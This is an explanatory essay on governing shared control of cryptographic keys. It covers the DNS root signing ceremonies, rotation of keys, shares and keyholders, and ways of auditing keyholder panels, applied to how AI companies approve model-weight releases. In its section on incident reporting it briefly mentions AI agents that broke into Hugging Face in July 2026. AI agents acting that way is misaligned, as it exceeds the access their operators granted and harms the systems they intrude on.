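At the ceremony on 12 November 2026, the officers in Virginia helped sign for the first quarter of 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the script with handwritten notes, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system. A viewer can check that the right people opened the right bags and that the module signed the announced request. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an officer describes also checking seals and serial numbers in person.

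However, nobody can see inside the module, so viewers can believe that no other copy of the key exists only if they trust the manufacturer, the record of the key's creation, and the cameras and seals that guard the safes between ceremonies.

### Could the staff manage without the officers?

The 21 current officers and recovery shareholders come from 17 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. They are unpaid apart from travel support, and none may work for ICANN or Verisign. But one authority appoints them all. ICANN chose the first 21 in 2010, and under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA staff fill each vacancy from people who have volunteered. The staff also control the building, the safes and the administrator's key.

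Staff can also get into the boxes without the officers' keys. If a key is unavailable, the procedure is for staff to force the box open and check its contents. The keys therefore cannot prevent a break-in if enough staff agree to it. But they make a break-in conspicuous, because it would take several employees and leave a drilled lock, broken seals and either footage or a gap in the footage.

Two disruptions in 2020 tested this arrangement. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony in California, a safe accepted its combination but would not open. Kim Davies, who runs the IANA functions, describes in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* how a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. He reports that this was the first problem in ten years that could not be solved on the day. The ceremony went ahead three days late.

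Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), a board resolution of 16 April, ranked four options. The last was to stop signing and ask operators everywhere to turn off their checks. The board preferred a ceremony with the usual number of officers, or one with only American officers, but authorised a ceremony run only by staff if neither was possible. It said the sites were designed to allow this in a disaster.

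On 23 April 2020, seven people held a signing ceremony for the internet's root keys in California. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that officers had wrapped their keys in opaque material and sent them in tamper-evident bags, which staff were to open only during the ceremony. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* adds that different employees looked after the keys. The officers watched the ceremony by video and could raise concerns as it happened.

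The module still required three cards, but that day employees of one organisation held the cards and combinations and controlled the building. The officers had agreed to this and the public could watch, but the officers' control was nominal. When Davies outlined the plan to a mailing list for DNS operators, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their owners present "will shatter confidence" in the model. The board accepted that the plan might reduce trust. The decision was probably right, because the alternative could have broken a large part of the internet and no evidence has emerged that anyone misused the key. But it also showed that the organisation could proceed without the officers in the room when it judged the need great enough.

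Two other decisions deserve as much attention as the posted keys. An internal ICANN committee rewrote the governing rules on 6 April, and the officers were consulted but had no vote. The ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, and ICANN kept the extra ones until they were due. At Drift, approvals that stayed valid for days let attackers choose when to use them. ICANN's stored signatures were safer because each covered a fixed set of keys for fixed dates. But for the rest of 2020, ICANN did not need its officers' approval for anything.

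### Would an AI company's ceremony work as well?

Key ceremonies suit rare, planned acts, such as creating the key that encrypts the master copy of a model's weights or enrolling a new keyholder, but they are too slow for urgent ones. ICANN starts planning a ceremony six months ahead, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* allows 48 to 72 hours to assemble people for an emergency ceremony.

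Witnesses to a model release would also learn less than witnesses to a DNS signing, because they could confirm only which file the keyholders had signed. A DNS signature covers a short list of public keys that anyone can read and check afterwards.

The biggest difference between ICANN and an AI developer is motive. ICANN has little to gain by misusing the root key and would lose its reputation if it did. A developer might gain billions from an early release, so it would have much more reason to decide that an emergency justified opening the boxes. An AI company that copied ICANN's arrangement would therefore need to put at least one of the safes in another organisation's building, split the choice of officers among several authorities, and let the officers vote on changes to the rules.

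### New keys

Rotation can mean replacing the key, the shares or the people, and each stops a different attack. Replacing the key defeats anyone who has copied the old one, as long as everyone stops accepting the old key.

ICANN has replaced the DNS root's key-signing key twice. The first key dated from 2010, and CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reports that its replacement in 2018 came a year later than planned. The second change took place as scheduled at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reports no sign of widespread disruption. Five days later, JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry, said that ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

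The change took so long because millions of computers had to receive the new key. ICANN published it in January 2025, 21 months before using it. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, many computers accept a new key automatically once it has been published for a set period with the current key's signature. A thief who had secretly copied the current key could therefore try to sign a successor of their own, and the waiting period gives people time to notice. A panel of keyholders that elects its own successors has the same weakness, because an attacker who controls the panel can also choose its replacements.

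Organisations tend to forget to revoke old keys and permissions, as the owners of the Ronin bridge did with a signing permission. ICANN schedules revocation as part of changing a key. Its procedure also requires staff to delete the old key from each module and destroy the backups that contain it. In August 2026 staff destroyed two old modules on camera, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate of their destruction.

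An AI company that replaces the key to its encrypted weights also has to find and destroy every backup made under the old key, because a thief with that key can still open those backups. If the thief already has a copy encrypted under the old key, replacing the key won't stop them from decrypting it.

### New shares of the same secret

Replacing a key can be slow and expensive, but keyholders can replace their shares without changing the secret. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) considers an attacker who moves through a network like a virus, controlling only a fraction of the machines at any moment but possibly infecting all of them over time. If the shares never change, an attacker can steal them one at a time over several years.

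In *Proactive secret sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed how to renew the shares periodically. Moti Yung, who co-wrote both papers, was the trustee whose lost key voided the cryptographers' election in 2025.

Ann, Ben and Cara's shares of the secret 5 were 8, 0 and 3, which are points on the line 5 + 3x modulo 11. To renew them, the keyholders add a line that passes through zero at x = 0, so that the secret does not move. They can do this without a dealer:

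1. Each keyholder privately picks a slope at random. Ann picks 1, Ben 6 and Cara 8.
2. Each sends the others their points on that line. At x = 1, Ann has 1 from her own line, 6 from Ben's and 8 from Cara's.
3. Each adds everything received to the old share. Ann gets 8 + 1 + 6 + 8 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11.
4. Everyone erases the old share and the numbers used to update it.

The three slopes add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11, so the keyholders have added the line 4x. Ann's share is now 1, Ben's is 8 and Cara's is 4. Ann and Cara can still recover the secret. The line rises by 3 over the two steps from Ann's point to Cara's, so its slope is 7, since 2 × 7 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from Ann's point, the height is 1 − 7 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11, so the secret is 5.

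Suppose a thief stole Ann's old share, 8, last year and steals Cara's new share, 4, today. The height changes by 4 − 8 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The two points are two steps apart, so the slope appears to be 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 is also 7 modulo 11. One step back from Ann's point is 8 − 9 = −1, so the thief gets 10 instead of the real secret, 5. In a November 1995 mailing list message, Amir Herzberg explained that an attacker now had to break into most of the servers in the same period, because shares from one period are useless in the next.

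If each share is stolen independently at a steady rate of 5% a year, the chance that a thief has taken a particular share after t years is 1 − e^(−0.05t), which is 4.9% after one year and 22.1% after five. Under a 2-of-3 rule without renewal, the chance that a thief has at least two shares after five years is 3 × 0.221² × 0.779 + 0.221³, or about 12.5%. With yearly renewal, the thief has to take at least two shares in the same year, which has a 0.69% chance each year, or about 3.4% over five years.

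| Chance of losing the secret within five years | Never renewed | Renewed yearly | Renewed monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 12.5% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 0.004% |

These figures assume that each theft is a single event. An intruder who remains on Ann's computer gets her new share as soon as she does, and a bribed keyholder passes the new share on. Renewal does not protect against either of them, or against one event that exposes several shares at once.

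Renewal also depends on people erasing their old shares. If Ann and Cara each leave their old share in a backup, a thief who finds both backups gets 8 and 3 and can work out the secret, 5, no matter how many times the keyholders have renewed since. Attackers may also interfere with renewal by delaying messages, so that some keyholders finish and others do not. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a protocol that does not depend on messages arriving on time.

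ICANN's recovery shareholders do not renew their shares regularly. When one retires, the successor receives the same smart card in its sealed bag. Issuing new shares would require all seven shareholders to attend, although only five are needed to use them. Reusing the shares is tolerable because they are hard to copy without breaking the seal, but a share that a retiring keyholder could memorise or photograph would need renewal at every handover.

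### New people

Replacing people is the only kind of rotation that removes a bribed keyholder. It may also make bribery harder by interrupting the repeated dealings through which a briber and an official can learn to trust each other.

Klaus Abbink tested this in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-corruption Policy* (2004). Participants playing firms could send money to participants playing officials, who could keep it whether or not they made the decision the firm wanted. That decision harmed the other participants. In some sessions the same pairs played together throughout, while in others the experimenters randomly matched firms with new officials every round. With rotation, bribes fell by almost half and the number of harmful decisions caused by bribery fell by about two thirds. An official who would never meet the firm again had no reason to make the decision it wanted, so the firm had little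 reason to pay.

Real rotation is much slower. An official who moves every three years still has time to build trust with a briber, and a firm that stays in business can gain a reputation for paying each successor. A bribe for one release of a model's weights also does not need a long relationship, particularly if software can guarantee the payment. Abbink's result therefore supports rotation more strongly for keyholders who handle a stream of similar requests, such as requests for access to weights, than for those who make one major decision.

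Banks use a shorter absence to expose fraud. In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Many frauds need constant attention, because the culprit has to keep replacing false entries before someone checks them. A substitute may find what the culprit has been hiding, so the absence has to last long enough for pending transactions to clear, and the absent employee must not be able to work remotely. Jérôme Kerviel, the Société Générale trader, reportedly took only four days off in 2007.

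Someone else has to pursue the questions that an absence raises. One of Nick Leeson's absences left Barings unable to explain a shortfall, but the bank did not stop him.

Mandatory leave would uncover only some kinds of misconduct by keyholders. If Ben regularly signs on Cara's behalf with her device, a fortnight without either of them in the office may expose the arrangement. Leave would not reveal a single corrupt approval, because it needs no upkeep. The substitute must also use a separate key. If Cara lends hers to a colleague before going on holiday, the organisation has introduced the key sharing that leave is meant to expose.

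### How often should keyholders change?

IANA tries to balance turnover against the loss of experience. Officers can be compulsorily retired after five years, but staff may retire no more than one for length of service at each regular ceremony, so that the remaining officers can teach the newcomer. Ten of the fourteen original officers served for at least 12 years. Since 2022 IANA has replaced 11 of the 14, including all seven in Virginia. Recovery shareholders have no term limit, and three of the seven have been in place since 2010.

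The limit on retirements also slows a takeover. A site normally holds two ceremonies a year, so replacing three long-serving officers, enough for a quorum, takes about a year from the first replacement to the third. But ICANN would choose all three successors, and a faction could try to install its own candidate each time.

The best interval depends on whether keyholders tend to go wrong before they are appointed or afterwards. Suppose that a 3-of-5 panel lasts 20 years, that each new appointee has a 5% chance of already serving an attacker, and that each honest keyholder has a 2% chance of being corrupted in any year. If the organisation replaces the whole panel at once, the chance that an attacker controls a quorum at some point is:

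- 26% if the same five people serve for all 20 years
- 8.7% if the organisation replaces them every five years
- 5.7% if it replaces them every year
- 11% if it replaces them every three months

In this calculation, which uses invented numbers, replacing keyholders every three months is worse than replacing them every five years, because 80 rounds of appointments give the attacker too many attempts. Any scheme in which some appointees arrive corrupt will reach a point where faster rotation makes things worse, though better vetting moves that point towards shorter terms. The calculation leaves out the mistakes of inexperienced keyholders, which would favour longer terms.

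Former keyholders are another risk. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara retire, and three successors receive new shares of the same secret. If Ann and Ben kept their old shares, 8 and 0, they can still recover 5, and they may be easier to bribe now that they have no post to lose. Every complete change of panel creates another such group, so the organisation has to change the secret from time to time, as well as the shares. If keyholders have separate signing keys, the organisation only has to remember to delete the keys of those who leave from the register.

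### Committees that nobody can find

An organisation could go further and choose keyholders by lot, so that an attacker would not know whom to bribe or threaten. The cryptographer Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* (2020). Their method passes a secret between committees drawn from a large group of people:

1. Everyone in the group privately runs a lottery on their own computer. The winners become nominators, and nobody else knows who they are.
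2. Each nominator picks one person at random for the next committee. The nominator publishes a fresh public key and encrypts the matching private key so that only the chosen person can read it. Others see that a place has been filled but not who has filled it.
3. Members of the current committee encrypt new shares for those keys, publish them and erase their own.
4. Publishing reveals who the current members are, but by then they no longer have any shares to steal.

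The nomination step gives an attacker an advantage. If the attacker controls a fifth of the group, a fifth of the nominators will choose accomplices, and the honest four-fifths will choose an accomplice a fifth of the time. On average, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%, of the next committee will be accomplices. The attacker's expected share of the committee reaches half once they control about 29% of the group, so the method needs more than 70% of the group to be honest.

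It also needs a committee large enough that an attacker who controls a minority of the pool is unlikely to get a majority of the seats by chance. If an attacker controlled 20% of a pool of reviewers and an AI company drew five of them at random for each request, the attacker would have at least three of the five 5.8% of the time. A developer who could resubmit a rejected request every month would have about an even chance of drawing such a panel within a year. A refusal would therefore have to bind later panels unless the request had materially changed.

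Random selection can also weaken accountability and expertise. A hidden member can reveal themselves to a briber, and in a small field such as AI safety the pool might contain only a few dozen qualified people, whom an attacker could approach in advance. Drawing keyholders by lot does stop the appointing authority from picking a friendly panel for a particular request. The authority can still decide who goes into the pool, so several authorities should share that choice.

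## How can an outsider tell whether shared control is real?

A company can rotate its keyholders, choose them by lot and film its key ceremonies, and the panel may still approve whatever the chief executive wants. An outsider usually sees only that the panel has approved every request so far. A captured panel would have that record, but so would an honest panel that had received only good requests.

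An outsider learns little from past approvals when requests are rare. Suppose an honest panel would refuse one request in 20. The chance that it approves 30 in a row is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so 30 straight approvals are weak evidence of capture. At ten requests a year, the chance of an honest panel approving every request would take about six years to fall below 5%.

### Refusals and changed requests

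The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists, refused 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied that the count left out applications the government had changed or withdrawn after the court's questions. Over three months that year, 24.4% of the matters before the court ended with substantive changes.

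Changes to requests are often a better sign of real control than refusals, since a panel that asks good questions may rarely need to refuse. But a panel that hears only one side can still miss errors. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court heard only the government's side when it approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

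A company can fake a record of refusals by submitting a few requests it knows the panel will turn down, and a record of corrections by leaving small mistakes for the panel to fix. It can also keep a refusal off the record by withdrawing the request just before the vote, unless the system records each request on arrival. Refusals that harm the company, such as by delaying a launch, are the strongest evidence. An outsider should also check whether the keyholders who refused still have their posts a year later.

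Individual votes contain more information than the panel's decisions. If each of five keyholders independently objected to one request in 20, the chance of 30 requests without an objection would be about one in 2,200. Honest keyholders who confer before voting will agree more often than this calculation assumes, so each should record a first opinion before talking to the others.

### Requests that ought to be refused

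In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, invented a company and applied for a licence to buy radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the licence within 28 days. The investigators also applied to a state regulator but gave up when its staff said they would visit the company's premises. Both regulators had ordinary records of approving licences, and the difference between them appeared only when they received false applications.

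Testers could do the same to a panel of keyholders by taking a genuine request to release a model and adding a failed safety test or a hash that doesn't match the file. The computers that run the model would have to reject the file even if all five keyholders approved it.

A few tests can't prove much. If a panel refuses ten bad requests out of ten, an auditor can be 95% confident only that it would approve fewer than about 26% of such requests. Thirty refusals out of 30 lower that to about 10%, but a panel that decides ten real requests a year would notice 30 fake ones. Scoring five keyholders separately gives 50 judgments from ten tests, but these aren't independent, because people who work from the same documents tend to make the same mistakes.

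A test doesn't work if the keyholders are warned in advance, as the guards at Y-12 were. Keyholders can also pass by refusing anything unusual, so the auditor has to count the good requests they refuse. Someone caught submitting a harmful request could claim that it was a test, but a sealed list of the tests, held outside the company, would show whether that was true.

The bigger weakness is that false requests measure attention better than loyalty. A keyholder who takes orders from the chief executive can refuse a false request and still approve the one the chief executive wants. Testers can get closer to measuring loyalty by planting a defect in a request that the chief executive clearly wants approved. The chief executive would have to accept in advance that this might happen, without knowing when, and the tests would delay some real launches by a few days.

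### A log that nobody can quietly edit

The best working example of a public record is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Hundreds of organisations can issue these certificates, and any of them can issue one for a site it has nothing to do with. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar created hundreds of false certificates, including one that someone used to spy on Gmail users in Iran.

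Google engineers responded by designing public logs:

1. The issuer sends each certificate to a log, which returns a signed receipt.
2. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, until one hash covers everything. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash.
3. Browsers such as Chrome refuse certificates that come without receipts.
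4. Anyone can search the logs for certificates in their own name.

Checking that one entry is among a million takes only about 20 other hashes, so an outsider can verify it without reading the rest.

In September 2015, Google searched the logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, which owned the issuer, said that employees had created it for testing, and reported 23 such certificates. Google found more after a few minutes searching the logs. Symantec then found another 164 certificates for 76 real domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Browser makers eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

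The logs don't prevent false certificates, and they help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025 the Croatian issuer Fina created 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. They went unnoticed in the logs until September 2025. Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had missed them.

A log of keyholders' decisions would need an entry for every request, vote, change of membership and use of an override. It would also need an equivalent of the browser's refusal, so that servers load only models with a receipt. Otherwise a company could release a model without logging it. The log's operator could also show one version of the log to a regulator and another to the public, so independent organisations should compare the final hashes or sign them. The rules should specify what each entry contains,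 because a company could otherwise fill the log with entries too vague to be useful.

### Rules, amendments and overrides

Published rules let an outsider count how many appointing authorities it takes to fill a quorum. Companies seldom have to publish enough for this, and the non-profit law expert Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed". Even a complete set of rules can mislead if a private agreement determines whom an appointing authority chooses. The company should therefore also declare that no such agreement exists, in a document where a false statement has legal consequences.

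The rule for amendments matters as much as the rule for approvals. If a company can change the approval threshold and release a model the next day, the threshold does not constrain it. Amendments should therefore need the keyholders' agreement, take effect after a public waiting period and apply only to later requests.

An inspector should look for emergency overrides in the machines as well as the documents, because an override may exist under another name, such as a maintenance account. The inspector should list everyone who can change the program that checks signatures, edit the register of keyholders or load an unapproved file, and then ask one of them to try to do so on a test system. A log that shows no overrides is only partly reassuring, because a chief executive who can threaten to use an override may never need to use it.

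Frequent use of an override is a clearer sign of trouble. In 2006 Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a hospital records system that let staff open files outside their normal permissions if they gave a reason. Staff did this too often for it to count as an exception. The log was so large and the reasons so uninformative that nobody could realistically audit it for misuse.

### What the law requires companies to report

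California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, could make breaking an approval rule a legal violation. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance and the protection of unreleased weights. If the framework says that three keyholders must approve a release, ignoring them can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can amend its framework and has 30 days to publish the change, so it could drop the rule and give a few executives private access to a model before it has to tell the public.

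The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a bribed quorum copied a model for a foreign government and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it.

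After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

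European rules are broader. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of weights falls under the five-day rule whether or not anyone is hurt. The code also lists senior management among possible insider threats. But it defines theft of weights as access by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor", and a company could argue that a bribed quorum's signatures authorised the copy.

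Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. They write that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI published the post before it told the Office.

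Staff can report what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other employees are still protected if they report a violation of the law, including a breach of the published framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue. It also points out that the law does not cover contractors or board members. A keyholder who is not on the payroll may therefore have less protection than an engineer.

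Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter, except to any officer or director the report accuses. A company could meet these requirements with a channel that nobody trusts, so an outsider should ask how often staff use it. Under the European code, signs of a healthy culture include staff actively using such channels and saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

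In Europe, anyone with a professional connection to a provider can write to the AI Office anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, legal protection against retaliation has applied automatically to such reports only since 2 August 2026. The office allows itself three months, or six in exceptional cases, to say what it has done, and a captured panel could approve several releases in that time.

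The EU AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law and must rely on journalists, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes one such outside check. The Midas Project, a watchdog, compared OpenAI's published commitments with its releases and said that risk assessments OpenAI had promised were missing.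 It could make this comparison only because the commitments were public.

California may soon do more of its own checking. Newsom has signed laws that set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) also recommended mandatory outside testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, none of which is law yet. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

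### Auditing an invented company

Suppose an AI company called Tarnfield requires three of five keyholders to approve a release. Its board appoints three of the keyholders and a charitable foundation appoints two. All five sign through one application, which the engineering department runs. In an emergency, the chief executive can release a model without their approval. The keyholders have approved all 30 requests they have received.

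| Question | Answer at Tarnfield |
|---|---|
| How many appointing authorities does it take to fill a quorum? | One, the board |
| How many displays must an attacker control to deceive a quorum? | One |
| Who can act without a quorum, and who would find out? | The chief executive; nobody has to be told |
| Has the panel refused or changed a request at a cost to the company? | No refusals, and no record of changes |
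| Does the panel refuse planted bad requests? | Nobody has tried |
| Can outsiders check that the log is complete, and does anyone read it? | The company keeps it private |
| Can every keyholder safely report a problem outside the company? | Not clearly, since the foundation's two are not employees |

An auditor can answer the first three questions before the scheme has made any decisions, and Tarnfield fails all three. When two authorities appoint five keyholders, one must appoint at least three, so Tarnfield's appointments would fail however they were divided. Adding a third authority would fix this if no authority appointed more than two keyholders. Raising the threshold to four would also work with the present split, but it would raise the chance of a lockout from 0.1% to 2.3% if each keyholder were unavailable 5% of the time.

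An outsider can measure the effect of the shared application and the override in the same way. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each keyholder, the same chance of controlling the chief executive and a 2% chance of controlling the application, all independently. The 3-of-5 rule alone would give a 0.1% chance of a compromised release. Adding the application raises it to 2.1%, and adding the override raises it further to 7.0%. If Tarnfield abolished the panel and let the chief executive approve everything through the same application, the chance would be 6.9%. The five keyholders therefore provide no protection against an attacker or against a chief executive who declares an emergency.

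Tarnfield could let the chief executive use the override only to stop a model or restore a version the panel had already approved. If the keyholders also compared two applications from independent suppliers, each with a 2% risk, the chance would fall to about 0.16%. These figures don't account for the board's power to choose a compliant majority, which the change in appointments is needed to address.

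### Does openness endanger the keyholders?

Publishing all this could help bribers and kidnappers choose their targets and check that keyholders had obeyed.

Most of the information an outsider needs doesn't identify any keyholder. Tarnfield could publish the threshold, the rules for appointment and removal, and the log, listing each keyholder only by seat number and appointing authority. It could publish individual votes a year later, or give them only to an auditor.

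Someone still has to check the names for conflicts of interest, such as a keyholder whose spouse works for the chief executive. Regulators already receive sensitive information on similar terms. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues suggest in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies report signs of insider threats to regulators in confidence and leave them out of public summaries. California exempts incident and whistleblower reports from its public records law, and from 2027 it will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

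If the checking is confidential, outsiders have to trust the checker. An auditor whom the company selects and pays may be no more independent than the keyholders, and attackers have reason to steal or buy a regulator's list of names, as the French tax official's alleged sales of investors' details suggest. Because names are hard to keep secret, the threshold, the waiting periods and the separate displays have to work even when an attacker knows who every keyholder is.
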